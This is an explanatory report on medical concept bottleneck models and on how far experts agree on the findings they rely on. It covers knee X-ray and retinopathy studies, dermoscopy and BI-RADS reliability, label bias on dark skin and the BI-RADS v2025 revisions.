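# Medical AI trained on expert-defined concepts when the definitions are later revised

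## How medical models are trained on expert-defined concepts

Some medical AI models learn to recognise findings that experts have named and defined, such as a bone spur or an irregular margin, and base a diagnosis on them. Experts sometimes revise those definitions later, but the trained model keeps applying the old ones. For example, specialists traditionally diagnosed diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, from stereo photographs of the eye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section, has since become the reference test for swelling that reaches the centre. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) applied both methods to 819 people with diabetes in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and the photograph readers identified only 6 of the 19 cases that OCT showed. Training labels from those readers would have recorded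 the other 13 people as free of the condition.

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) is the clearest example of a model that reaches its answer through named findings. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and standard form. Researchers had built similar systems a decade earlier to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks, which predict the answer directly from the pixels, soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that an ordinary network can be converted into a CBM simply by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

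The resulting model has two stages. The concept predictor, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and produces a list of concept values, c = g(x). The label head, f, takes that list and produces the diagnosis, y = f(c). The head never receives the image, so all the information it uses has to pass through the concept values, hence the name "bottleneck". Developers need cases labeled with both concepts and a diagnosis to train the model, but the trained model needs only the image.

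Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- Independent training teaches f to predict the diagnosis from the experts' own concept labels, and separately teaches g to reproduce those labels. The two stages meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training starts with g and then teaches f to predict the diagnosis from g's outputs, so that f can adapt to g's systematic errors.
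- Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise a single sum: (error in the diagnosis) + λ × (total error in the concepts).

The number λ sets how much weight joint training gives to matching the experts' concept labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without those labels, and as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, the model's version of a concept can shift away from the experts' version if that improves the diagnosis.

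Developers also have to choose what kind of value passes through the bottleneck. A hard concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A soft concept is a probability, say 0.7 for a bone spur, or the raw score from which the network computes that probability. In independent training, the label head learns from hard values, while the label heads of Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint classifiers received raw scores. Usage is still mixed. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) defines each concept detector as a probability estimate but the label head as a function of zeros and ones. Soft values preserve the model's uncertainty, but they can also carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the concept's name covers, a problem known as leakage.

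### The knee X-ray task

In their medical experiment, Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The data consisted of 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The diagnosis was the knee's Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity from 0 to 4. The ten concepts were bone spurs (osteophytes) at four sites, hardening of the bone (sclerosis) at the same four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Each concept was graded instead of marked present or absent, so the model predicted numbers for both the concepts and the diagnosis.

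Radiologists supplied the labels, but the number of readers varied by concept. Two expert readers assigned the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. If they disagreed about whether a knee fell below grade 2, or about the direction of change between visits, a third reader also assigned a grade. If that grade matched neither of the others, all three met to agree on one. Two readers also scored joint space narrowing, but only one scored bone spurs and sclerosis, so eight of the ten concepts relied on a single person's reading of each X-ray.

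The sequential and joint models had a root-mean-square error (RMSE, a typical size of error) of 0.418 on X-rays held back from training, on a scale that ran from 0 to 3 after the researchers merged the two lowest grades. The independent model's error was 0.435 and an ordinary network's was 0.441. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy here, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the dataset to perform about as well as the ordinary network. But when Koh and colleagues trained models to tell 200 bird species apart, the best CBM got 19.9% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

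The CBM's distinguishing feature was intervention, in which a user corrects a predicted concept and the label head recomputes the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee data by replacing the model's predicted values with the grades that the readers had recorded. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers chose these two by first ranking the concepts by how much each correction helped on separate validation data.

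The benefit of corrections depended on the training method. The independent model did best when the readers' values replaced all ten concepts, as expected, because its label head had learned from those values. Without any corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. One joint model with a very small λ became slightly less accurate when it received the readers' values, because its internal concepts no longer matched theirs. High diagnostic accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a user's corrections will help.

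No radiologist took part in the simulation. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, and noted that proof would need studies with people. The corrections also came from the same set of readings, under the same definitions, as the training labels. The experiment therefore tests how well a user can bring the model back into line with those definitions, but not whether the definitions are still right.

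### Diabetic retinopathy

A second medical case had less favourable results. In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) built a sequential CBM to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Its six concepts were microaneurysms (small bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates, intraretinal microvascular abnormalities and neovascularisation (the growth of new vessels). A deep network predicted these concepts from a photograph, and a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, converted the predictions into a grade from 0 to 4.

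One of their images, from an eye at level 4, shows how an intervention runs:

1. The concept predictor produces six scores. The score for neovascularisation is too low, although the image does contain new vessels.
2. The label head combines the six scores and arrives at level 3.
3. A user who notices the missing finding raises its score to a value that stands for "present". Because the scores are soft, there is no obvious value to enter, so Storås and Sundgaard used the 99th percentile of the scores on the training images.
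4. The label head recomputes the grade from the corrected score and arrives at level 4.

The correction applies only to that image. The concept predictor does not change and can make the same mistake on the next patient.

Storås and Sundgaard also used recorded labels in place of a user's corrections. Correcting wrong concepts across the whole test set raised balanced accuracy, which gives each grade equal weight, from 56.0% to 59.0%, but lowered plain accuracy from 55.0% to 54.0%. Correcting concepts only for the images that the model had misgraded raised balanced accuracy much more, to 69.4%. That gain is hard to reproduce in a clinic, where nobody knows in advance which images the model has misgraded.

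Before any correction, an ordinary network reached 66.7% plain accuracy on the same test set and the CBM reached 55.0%, although their balanced accuracy was about the same. On a broader test set drawn from four sources, the ordinary network scored 81.2% and the CBM 24.8%. The shortage of concept labels explains much of this gap. Only one dataset, with 1,842 images, had both the grades and all six concepts, and only 49 of its images showed neovascularisation. The ordinary network needed no concept labels, so it could learn from more than 33,800 images. A CBM limited to the four most common concepts could train on additional datasets, and it reached 71.9% on the broader test.

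### Where expert consensus enters

Both studies depend on experts agreeing on the list of concepts, the labels on the training cases and the definition of the diagnosis.

The list of concepts determines the concept predictor's outputs. Koh and colleagues started with 18 findings recorded by the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which radiologists already use to assign the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. They dropped eight, covering cysts, calcium deposits and bone loss at various sites, because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked each one and including such rare findings made the grading worse. As a result, a clinician who sees a cyst cannot enter that finding into the model.

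The labels determine what each output means in practice. A concept predictor for "bone spur" learns whatever the readers marked as a bone spur, even if that differs from the definition. The same is true for the dermoscopy datasets, in which labellers mark named patterns on magnified images of skin lesions. Some knee labels did not come from a reader, because the Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed bone spurs and sclerosis only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zero for everyone else, so "absent" in the training data sometimes means that the feature was never assessed.

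The definition of the diagnosis sets the target for the label head. In medicine, this definition often refers to the concepts. For example, Koh and colleagues note that bone spurs mark osteoarthritis. Such definitions leave room for interpretation. *Assessment of a novel deep learning-based software developed for automatic feature extraction* reports that ambiguous terms in the Kellgren-Lawrence system reduce agreement between readers and between one reader's repeated gradings. A training set can also depart from the official scale for practical reasons. Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1 because the zeros in the knee data made most grade 0 knees impossible to tell apart from grade 1 knees by their concepts.

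Storås and Sundgaard graded retinopathy severity on the scale that Wilkinson and colleagues proposed in 2003. That scale associates intraretinal microvascular abnormalities mainly with level 3, but several images labelled level 2 also contained them. A model trained on these labels can therefore learn a rule that differs from the published one even before anyone revises the definition.

Some newer projects tie the model even more closely to written criteria. *TRACE* (2026) uses a concept bottleneck model (CBM) to assess how patients with glioblastoma, a brain tumour, respond to treatment. The model's output has to follow explicit clinical criteria across a series of scans, so the definition covers change over time as well as the appearance of a single image.

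### Why developers want concepts, and what is in use

The main attraction of a CBM is that a clinician can check its reasoning. Many explanation methods produce a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a prediction. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, a 2026 study, points out that a bright area around the edge of a lung nodule does not show whether the model responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or texture. A CBM names the finding. Skirzyński and colleagues describe the same advantage for melanoma, where a clinician could check whether an image shows streaks and whether streaks raise the predicted risk as they should. If the finding is wrong, the clinician can correct it instead of accepting or rejecting the whole diagnosis.

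Developers also hope that checking and correction will earn trust. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) adds a regulatory motive, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European data protection law both emphasise transparency and human oversight.

There is little evidence that concepts help the people who use them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 members of the public on two tasks, spotting fraudulent emails and telling two sparrow species apart. In the email task, people were right 76% of the time working alone, 81% with the model's verdict, and 83% with its concepts as well. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues concluded that CBMs help when people find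 the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively interact with the model. It is doubtful that medical findings count as easy to identify, and the study included no clinicians.

Concept labels are also expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues call the need for them the most significant barrier to adoption, because labeling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. They surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs and only 6 used the knee X-rays.

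No CBM in the strict sense appears to be in documented clinical use as of late 2026. The closest system is LumineticsCore, a retinopathy screening system that Abràmoff and colleagues tested under its earlier name, IDx-DR. It has separate detectors for lesions such as microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and a separately trained algorithm combines their outputs to determine whether a patient has more than mild disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists it among three retinopathy systems with FDA clearance in 2026, and *LumineticsCore*, the product page of its maker, Digital Diagnostics, reports that offices across the United States use it. The design resembles a CBM, but the system works without a clinician reading the images or the results, so it lacks the step in which a user checks and corrects the findings.

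Commercial knee software resembles a CBM in what it reports. KOALA, which the FDA cleared in November 2019 according to Innolitics' copy of the record, reports bone spurs, sclerosis, joint space narrowing and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, much the same set as in Koh and colleagues' task. But *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided system for knee osteoarthritis assessment* describes modules that produce the findings and the grade in parallel, which implies that correcting a finding would not change the grade. A second product, RBknee, reports the same items, according to its Innolitics record. Both tools apply published criteria for the findings as well as the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, so revising the criteria or the scale would affect them even though neither is a CBM.

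## How far experts agree on the concepts

Only one reader scored bone spurs and sclerosis in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, so nobody can tell from that dataset whether a second reader would have marked the same features. In reliability studies, several experts rate the same cases independently, and researchers calculate how closely their answers match.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

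The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It can look high even when the raters are mostly guessing, because two people will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater answered "present" at their usual rate but chose the images at random. If rater A marks a finding as present in a fraction a of the images and rater B does so in a fraction b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

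Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare findings. Suppose two dermatologists review the same 1,000 images and each marks a certain finding in 40 of them (4%). By chance, both would mark it present in 0.16% of the images and absent in 92.16%, so p_e is 92.3%. If they actually agree on 94% of the images, kappa is only about 0.22. Of the 940 images they agree on, 930 are ones where neither saw the finding. Both mark it in just 10 images, and each marks another 30 that the other doesn't. A model trained on one dermatologist's labels would learn the finding from 40 examples, 30 of which the other would reject. If each dermatologist marked the finding in half of the images, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

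Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each image, researchers calculate the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer. If three of five observers mark a blue-white veil and two do not, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, and the image scores 0.4. The average score over all images replaces p_o. For a yes-or-no finding, the chance term is q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of all answers that are "present". Some studies instead report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

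It is safer to compare kappa values than the words used to describe them, because fields label the same value differently. *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density* uses a common scale on which a kappa of 0.45 is "moderate". The same value is "good" on the scale in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), a study of psychiatric diagnosis.

### Findings in skin lesions

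Dermoscopy supplies many of the concepts in medical concept bottleneck models (CBMs). In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five observers marked features in the same 200 images, 99 of them showing melanomas. One observer had more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, two had more than five and two had less than five. Most Fleiss' kappas fell between 0.3 and 0.5. Agreement was highest for shiny white streaks, at 0.55. It was 0.35 for blue-white veil and 0.05, barely better than chance, for structureless brown areas.

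Agreement depended on how the question was asked. The same observers, looking at the same images, had a kappa of 0.49 when judging whether a lesion's structures were asymmetric at all, but 0.36 when choosing between zero, one and two axes of asymmetry. Part of that drop occurs because Fleiss' kappa treats "one axis" against "two axes" as a complete disagreement. Agreement was lower still for two recently described features, prominent skin markings (0.23) and blue-black pigmentation (0.18), even though Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues considered both well defined.

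A larger study found less agreement. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, recruited participants through the website of the International Dermoscopy Society and analysed the answers of 130 people, 121 of whom used dermoscopy regularly. Participants marked individual features, without giving a diagnosis, on 477 lesions (119 melanomas and 358 naevi, or moles). They worked in sets of about 40 lesions, and a median of 12 people rated each lesion. The two studies used different statistics, so small differences between their results mean little, but some are large.

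| Feature | Five observers (Fleiss' kappa, Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues) | 130 participants (ICC, Carrera and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks or structures | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Regression | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Negative pigment network | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Hypopigmented areas | 0.16 | 0.17 |
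| Structureless areas (brown only in the smaller study) | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The five observers worked together on one project, whereas the 130 participants had trained in many different places. Carrera and colleagues posted tutorials with definitions, but participants could skip them. Rarity may also have lowered agreement on white shiny structures, which participants marked in only about 3% of their evaluations. It cannot be the whole explanation, because they marked comma-shaped blood vessels in about 5% and reached an ICC of 0.44, one of the highest in the study. Agreement was also comparatively high for judgements about the lesion as a whole, with an ICC of 0.43 for architectural disorder.

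Carrera and colleagues list several possible causes of the poor agreement. Participants may have had too little training or used personal definitions, and they viewed the images on uncalibrated screens. Some criteria may themselves be unreliable. Participants may also have formed an overall impression of the lesion first and then chosen features to fit it. In that case, a label for "blue-white veil" would partly reflect the labeller's guess about melanoma, and a CBM's concept predictor would learn that guess along with the visible feature.

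Both studies used pathology for the diagnosis, although Carrera and colleagues also accepted naevi that had stayed stable over time. They excluded lesions whose diagnosis was still equivocal after review, so their figures describe disagreement about visible features in lesions with a settled diagnosis. Any disagreement between pathologists would add uncertainty to the labels of a dataset that kept the equivocal cases.

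### Findings in breast images

Radiologists describe breast images with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard vocabulary published by the American College of Radiology. In one test of it, ten experienced academic radiologists at five medical centres independently read 250 mammograms. Earlier readers had judged every case suspicious, and biopsies had found cancer in 94. The ten radiologists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.82 for the presence of calcifications and 0.67 for a mass. It was only 0.28 for architectural distortion (tissue that looks pulled out of shape), 0.21 for a focal asymmetry (which appears on two views) and 0.09 for an asymmetry that appears on one view. Radiologists with ten or more years in practice did not agree more closely than the others.

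The same radiologists agreed less on the shape (0.51) and distribution (0.60) of calcifications than on their presence. A dataset's labels can therefore be reliable for whether calcifications are present but much less reliable for their type, which diagnosis often depends on.

Agreement on a finding can also differ between studies. For contrast-enhanced mammography, *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* reports the same 0.82 for small calcifications but 0.496 for architectural distortion. It gives readers' experience and recent improvements in image quality as possible reasons. For breast ultrasound, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found kappas of 0.66 for the orientation of a mass, 0.45 for its shape and 0.33 for its margin.

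### Psychiatric diagnoses

Experts can disagree about diagnoses as well as findings. Psychiatrists measured this disagreement while preparing the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), which defines disorders by lists of criteria. In the field trials, eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who saw the patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Each clinician conducted a normal clinical interview and then recorded the criteria on a computerised checklist.

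*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports sufficiently precise kappas for 23 diagnoses. Five were between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20. Among adults, kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which covers dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only 0.28 for major depressive disorder. It was almost exactly zero for mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis.

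Agreement also varied between hospitals that applied the same written criteria. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. For major depression, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites.

The field-trial report suggests one reason why agreement could be low for depression but high for PTSD. Many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician might record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while the other attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They would then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three diagnoses, even if they had noticed the same symptoms. Patients may also report different things in a second interview, a source of disagreement that does not arise when two readers study the same image.

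Agreement also appears to depend on how patients are assessed. *Navigating young minds*, a study of the Greek version of a standard interview schedule for children and adolescents, reports a kappa of 0.84 for DSM-5 major depression. The study included only 18 interviews and a different group of patients from the field trials, so it does not prove that structured questions would have raised agreement in those trials, but it does show that a low kappa for a diagnosis does not necessarily result from its definition alone.

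Psychiatrists differed on how much diagnostic agreement was enough. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a journal letter, objected in advance to the lower standard proposed for the DSM-5 trials. It cited a study of skin lesions in children in which the researchers themselves called a reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The upper end of that range counts as "good" on the DSM-5 scale.

### How SkinCon got its labels

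SkinCon is a collection of skin photographs labelled for 48 concepts, such as plaque, scale and erosion, and researchers use it to train and test concept-based models. Two dermatologists chose the terms from dermatology's vocabulary with the help of a standard textbook (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). A single dermatologist with six years of experience then labelled 3,230 images from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and 656 from the Diverse Dermatology Images collection. The labeller worked without detailed explanations of each concept, on the grounds that dermatologists learn these terms in training.

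In one of two checks on the labels, a board-certified dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082 labels, or 97.6%. The reviewer saw the concepts that the first dermatologist had marked and confirmed or rejected each one. This can catch concepts marked by mistake, but it doesn't measure how many the first dermatologist missed.

For the second check, two other dermatologists labelled 956 images independently, and their labels matched SkinCon's 94% of the time. Daneshjou and colleagues give no kappa. Most of the 48 concepts are rare, with only 22 appearing at least 50 times in the Fitzpatrick 17k images. A rough estimate from the published counts is that two people who marked each concept at random, but as often as SkinCon does, would agree on about 92 to 93% of all labels. If the 94% covers all 48 concepts, it is therefore weak evidence that the labels are reliable. Agreement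 on common concepts such as plaque could still be good, since the overall percentage does not separate them from the rare ones.

Some of the definitions are precise but hard to apply to a photograph. For example, a macule is a flat lesion smaller than 1 cm, and a patch is one larger than 1 cm. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from an image is subjective. Two dermatologists who know both definitions could therefore label the same lesion differently.

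### Redness on dark skin

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) audited SkinCon by comparing labels for light and dark skin within the same disease, and found a pattern that the overall agreement figure could not have shown. The audit first removed near-duplicate photographs, which left 2,217 of the 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, including 1,176 of light skin and 242 of dark skin.

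For each concept they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that the labeller marked the concept on dark skin divided by the odds on light skin, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds are the probability of a mark divided by the probability of no mark. For erythema, or redness of the skin, the ratio was 0.17, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.23. If the labeller marked erythema in 60% of light-skin images of a disease, a ratio of 0.17 would correspond to about 20% of dark-skin images. The odds of marking pigment changes were higher on dark skin, with ratios of 6.2 for darkened patches and 4.5 for lightened ones. Papule and scale, two concepts that do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

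Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on these labels and tested it on images it had not seen. They gave the model no information about skin type, but its predictions for erythema still had an odds ratio of 0.25, so it had learned the pattern from the photographs. If the labeller did miss redness on dark skin, the model will often miss it too, and a clinician who checks the prediction against the same photograph may not notice.

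The audit does not establish which labels are wrong. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so missed erythema most plausibly explains the low ratio. The difference in pigment changes may be partly real, because inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin. The researchers tested whether redness had been missed by using captions that other dermatologists had checked. If SkinCon's labeller had missed redness, captions for the images marked "no erythema" should mention it more often on dark skin. The odds ratio was 0.93, but the test was inconclusive, with only 109 images and an interval from 0.16 to 1.81. The dermatologists who checked the captions had also seen only the photographs, so they may have missed redness too.

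Three methods for finding wrong labels did worse than a crude baseline when Li and colleagues tested them on 643 captioned images that SkinCon labels as free of erythema. The captions for 188 of the images mentioned redness, so a good method would rank those 188 as the most likely to be mislabelled. The baseline, which ranked images only by how often SkinCon marks erythema in that disease, scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three methods scored 0.65, 0.63 and 0.48. All three relied on a model trained on the same labels being checked, and a model that has learned to overlook faint redness is unlikely to flag a label that overlooks it too. The captions may have favoured the baseline, since a dermatologist who expects redness in a disease is more likely to mention it.

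### What causes disagreement, and what kappa detects

Random disagreement arises when raters slip or when a case is borderline. It lowers kappa, and developers can reduce its effect by combining the answers of several raters. Having the same people rate the cases again helps to identify it, because random errors also make raters disagree with their own earlier answers. When 40 experienced dermoscopists rated 108 lesions over the internet for a consensus meeting in 2003, agreement between them was poor for most criteria, but observers were consistent with themselves. Random slips would not produce that result, which fits better with observers each applying their own stable version of a criterion.

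Systematic bias is a consistent lean in one direction. If only one rater has it, kappa falls, but kappa alone does not identify the cause. *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density* reports an example. Two readers classified the mammograms of 384 women, and the first put 40% of them in the two densest categories while the second put 28% there. Both readers chose those categories for 28% of the women, so almost all the disagreements were over women whom only the first reader had placed there. Those figures imply a kappa of a little over 0.7 for the split between dense and less dense, which most scales would call substantial. The one-sided pattern shows only when the readers' totals are compared.

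A bias that all the raters share does not lower kappa. Two dermatologists who both miss faint redness on dark skin will agree, so their kappa could be high even though their labels are wrong for a whole group of patients. Detecting such a bias requires either a comparison between groups, like the one Li and colleagues made, or better evidence than the photograph, such as an in-person examination.

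A poor definition can lower kappa by leaving raters to fill the gaps. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, summarise the standard definitions of dermoscopic concepts and say that they leave much room for interpretation. For example, a blue-whitish veil is defined as an irregular, structureless blotch with a blue hue under a whitish, glassy haze, but the definition gives no minimum size or strength of colour. Inadequate training or blurred images can lower kappa just as much, so a low value is a reason to examine the definition but does not show that it is at fault. A more direct test is to change the definition and have the same people rate the same cases again.

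Clearer rules can raise agreement between observers without settling which rules are right. *Classifying dermoscopic patterns of naevi in a case-control study of melanoma* (McWhirter, Duffy and colleagues, 2017) compared two systems for naming the pattern of a mole. One used explicit rules of appearance, and the other used a "1/3 major feature" criterion. Observers agreed closely under the rules of appearance. The two systems gave similar results for moles with a net-like pattern, but the rules of appearance classified slightly more moles as globular. A dataset labelled under either system could have a high kappa, but a model trained on one would still be slightly wrong by the standards of the other.

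### Low agreement and later revision

If vague definitions cause much of the disagreement, committees might next revise the definitions of the findings with the lowest kappas. Some evidence from psychiatry supports this. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that the editors of DSM-III, DSM-III-R and DSM-IV used field-trial results extensively when they adjusted the criteria before publication.

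Major depression fits the idea that poor agreement predicts revision less well. The DSM-5 trials tested the DSM-IV criteria unchanged, and agreement was 0.28. The new edition then added labels for patients with anxious or mixed features and dropped an exclusion for the recently bereaved, modest changes for a diagnosis with such poor agreement. *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, discusses the dropped exclusion. Autism spectrum disorder merged several earlier diagnoses and scored 0.69, but the trials used the new criteria, so this score cannot show whether agreement on the old ones would have predicted the merger.

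BI-RADS allows a slightly better test, because the radiologists and ultrasound readers described above used older editions of the vocabulary. The revisions listed in a summary of changes for the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) do not concentrate on the findings with the lowest kappas. The summary lists no new definition for asymmetry (0.09) or focal asymmetry (0.21), and the manual moves architectural distortion (0.28) to another heading. The definition of a mass (0.67) did change, because newer scanners can show on a single view what used to require two. In ultrasound, the wording of the terms for margin (the lowest kappa) and orientation (the highest) changed only slightly.

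The American College of Radiology's stated reasons help to explain the mismatch. They include new technology, simpler reporting, consistency between types of scan, and confusion between similar terms. A study of agreement could detect that confusion, but only if it reported which terms readers mix up. A single kappa for "margin" does not show this.

In dermoscopy, poor agreement persisted for years without prompting revision. The 2003 consensus meeting found poor agreement on most criteria. Thirteen years later, Carrera and colleagues found it again and noted that nobody had significantly revised any of the standard checklists to include newly described features. These comparisons cover only a few findings, and none of the reliability studies set out to predict revisions. On this evidence, a low kappa is a good indicator that the existing labels are unreliable, but it does not predict well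 which definition will change next.

### Agreement and validity

Experts can also agree on a finding that has little to do with the disease. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the trial results, calls reliability the first test of a diagnosis's validity, so others have to follow. The field-trial report gives the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably, though patients with a fever may have many different illnesses.

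In dermoscopy, concepts that experts agree on more can be less useful for diagnosis than concepts they agree on less. Dark brown colour had an ICC of 0.40, among the highest in the study by Carrera and colleagues. Yet participants saw it in 82% of their evaluations of naevi and 79% of their evaluations of melanomas, so it barely helps to tell them apart. White shiny structures had an ICC of only 0.16, but the odds of seeing them were 2.5 times as high in melanomas. The true link may be stronger, since disagreement between raters usually weakens a measured association. Carrera and colleagues recommend refining such criteria and the way doctors learn them. A developer who instead selected concepts by agreement alone would keep dark brown colour and discard white shiny structures.

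## Documented revisions of findings and diseases

Medical committees revise definitions for many reasons besides poor agreement, including new equipment, long-term follow-up of patients and larger databases. Some revisions only replace a word, while others change which patients are counted as having a disease. Breast imaging, dermoscopy, thyroid pathology and intensive care each offer an example.

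### Breast imaging: BI-RADS 2013 and v2025

Radiologists have used six versions of the BI-RADS vocabulary. In *BI-RADS v2025*, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) list earlier editions from 1993, 1995, 1998, 2003 and 2013. The American College of Radiology (2025) announced the current version, v2025, on 1 December 2025.

The College's BI-RADS committee and its subcommittees decided on the changes. The chair, Mary Newell, told Hudnall, a writer for the College's press, that the committee discussed possible changes at national meetings, then sent a draft to a deliberately broad group of readers, including users outside the United States, and adopted many of their comments. Published studies support some changes, but others rest on the committee's judgement about what makes reports clearer.

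The table below lists the main changes to the findings, taken from the comparison the American College of Radiology published alongside the manual. The College left minor changes out of it.

| Scan | 2013 edition | v2025 | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | A mass must appear on two views | One view can be enough on tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices | Newer scanners show more on a single view |
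| All types | No "lobulated" shape for a mass | "Lobulated" added | Allows a finer description of shape |
| Mammography | "Microlobulated" margin | Removed; radiologists now report "indistinct" | Avoids confusion with "lobulated" |
| Mammography | "Coarse or popcorn-like" and "dystrophic" calcifications | Both become "coarse" | Simplifies reports and describes appearance, not presumed cause |
| Mammography | "Round" calcifications, with "punctate" for the smallest | "Round" only | Measuring particles of about 0.5 mm is impractical |
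| Mammography | "Milk of calcium" | "Layering" | Describes appearance, not composition |
| Mammography | "Developing asymmetry" | Removed | Terms no longer include change over time |
| Mammography | A solitary dilated duct is suspicious unless tests show a benign cause | It can count as benign in a woman with no symptoms and no other suspicious finding | Reduces unnecessary follow-up |
| Ultrasound | No equivalent | "Non-mass lesion" added | Covers a distinct abnormality that lacks the borders of a mass |
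| Ultrasound | No equivalent | "Echogenic pseudocapsule" and "echogenic rind" added | Describe the tissue directly around a finding |
| Ultrasound | "Combined pattern" behind a mass | Removed | Any shadowing now counts as "shadowing" |
| MRI | "Focus", a very small bright spot | Removed | Sharper images let radiologists classify most spots as masses or non-mass enhancement |
| MRI | "Irregular" margin | "Indistinct" | "Irregular" is also the name of a shape |
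| MRI | No equivalent | Signal brightness of a mass and swelling around a tumour added | Support the assessment of a mass and of how far disease extends |

Some of these changes are simple substitutions. A developer can replace "milk of calcium" with "layering" without looking at the image again. "Lobulated" is harder to apply to old data. The 2013 edition let radiologists call a mass oval even if its outline had two or three gentle undulations, so some masses labeled "oval" now belong under "lobulated", and a developer cannot tell which ones from the old label. The difference has some clinical importance because a lobulated shape is slightly more suspicious than an oval one, according to Minichetti and colleagues.

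The 2003 edition included the shape "lobular", but the 2013 edition dropped it because radiologists confused it with "microlobulated". The new manual avoids this confusion by dropping "microlobulated" instead, and restores the shape as "lobulated". In this respect, labels made under the 2003 edition may fit the current vocabulary better than those made under the 2013 edition.

Minichetti and colleagues report that the ultrasound vocabulary still includes "microlobulated", so a finely scalloped margin now has different names on ultrasound and mammograms. They also say the term was removed from the MRI vocabulary, whereas the College's comparison shows "indistinct" replacing "irregular" there. Converting old labels therefore requires the official text for each type of scan.

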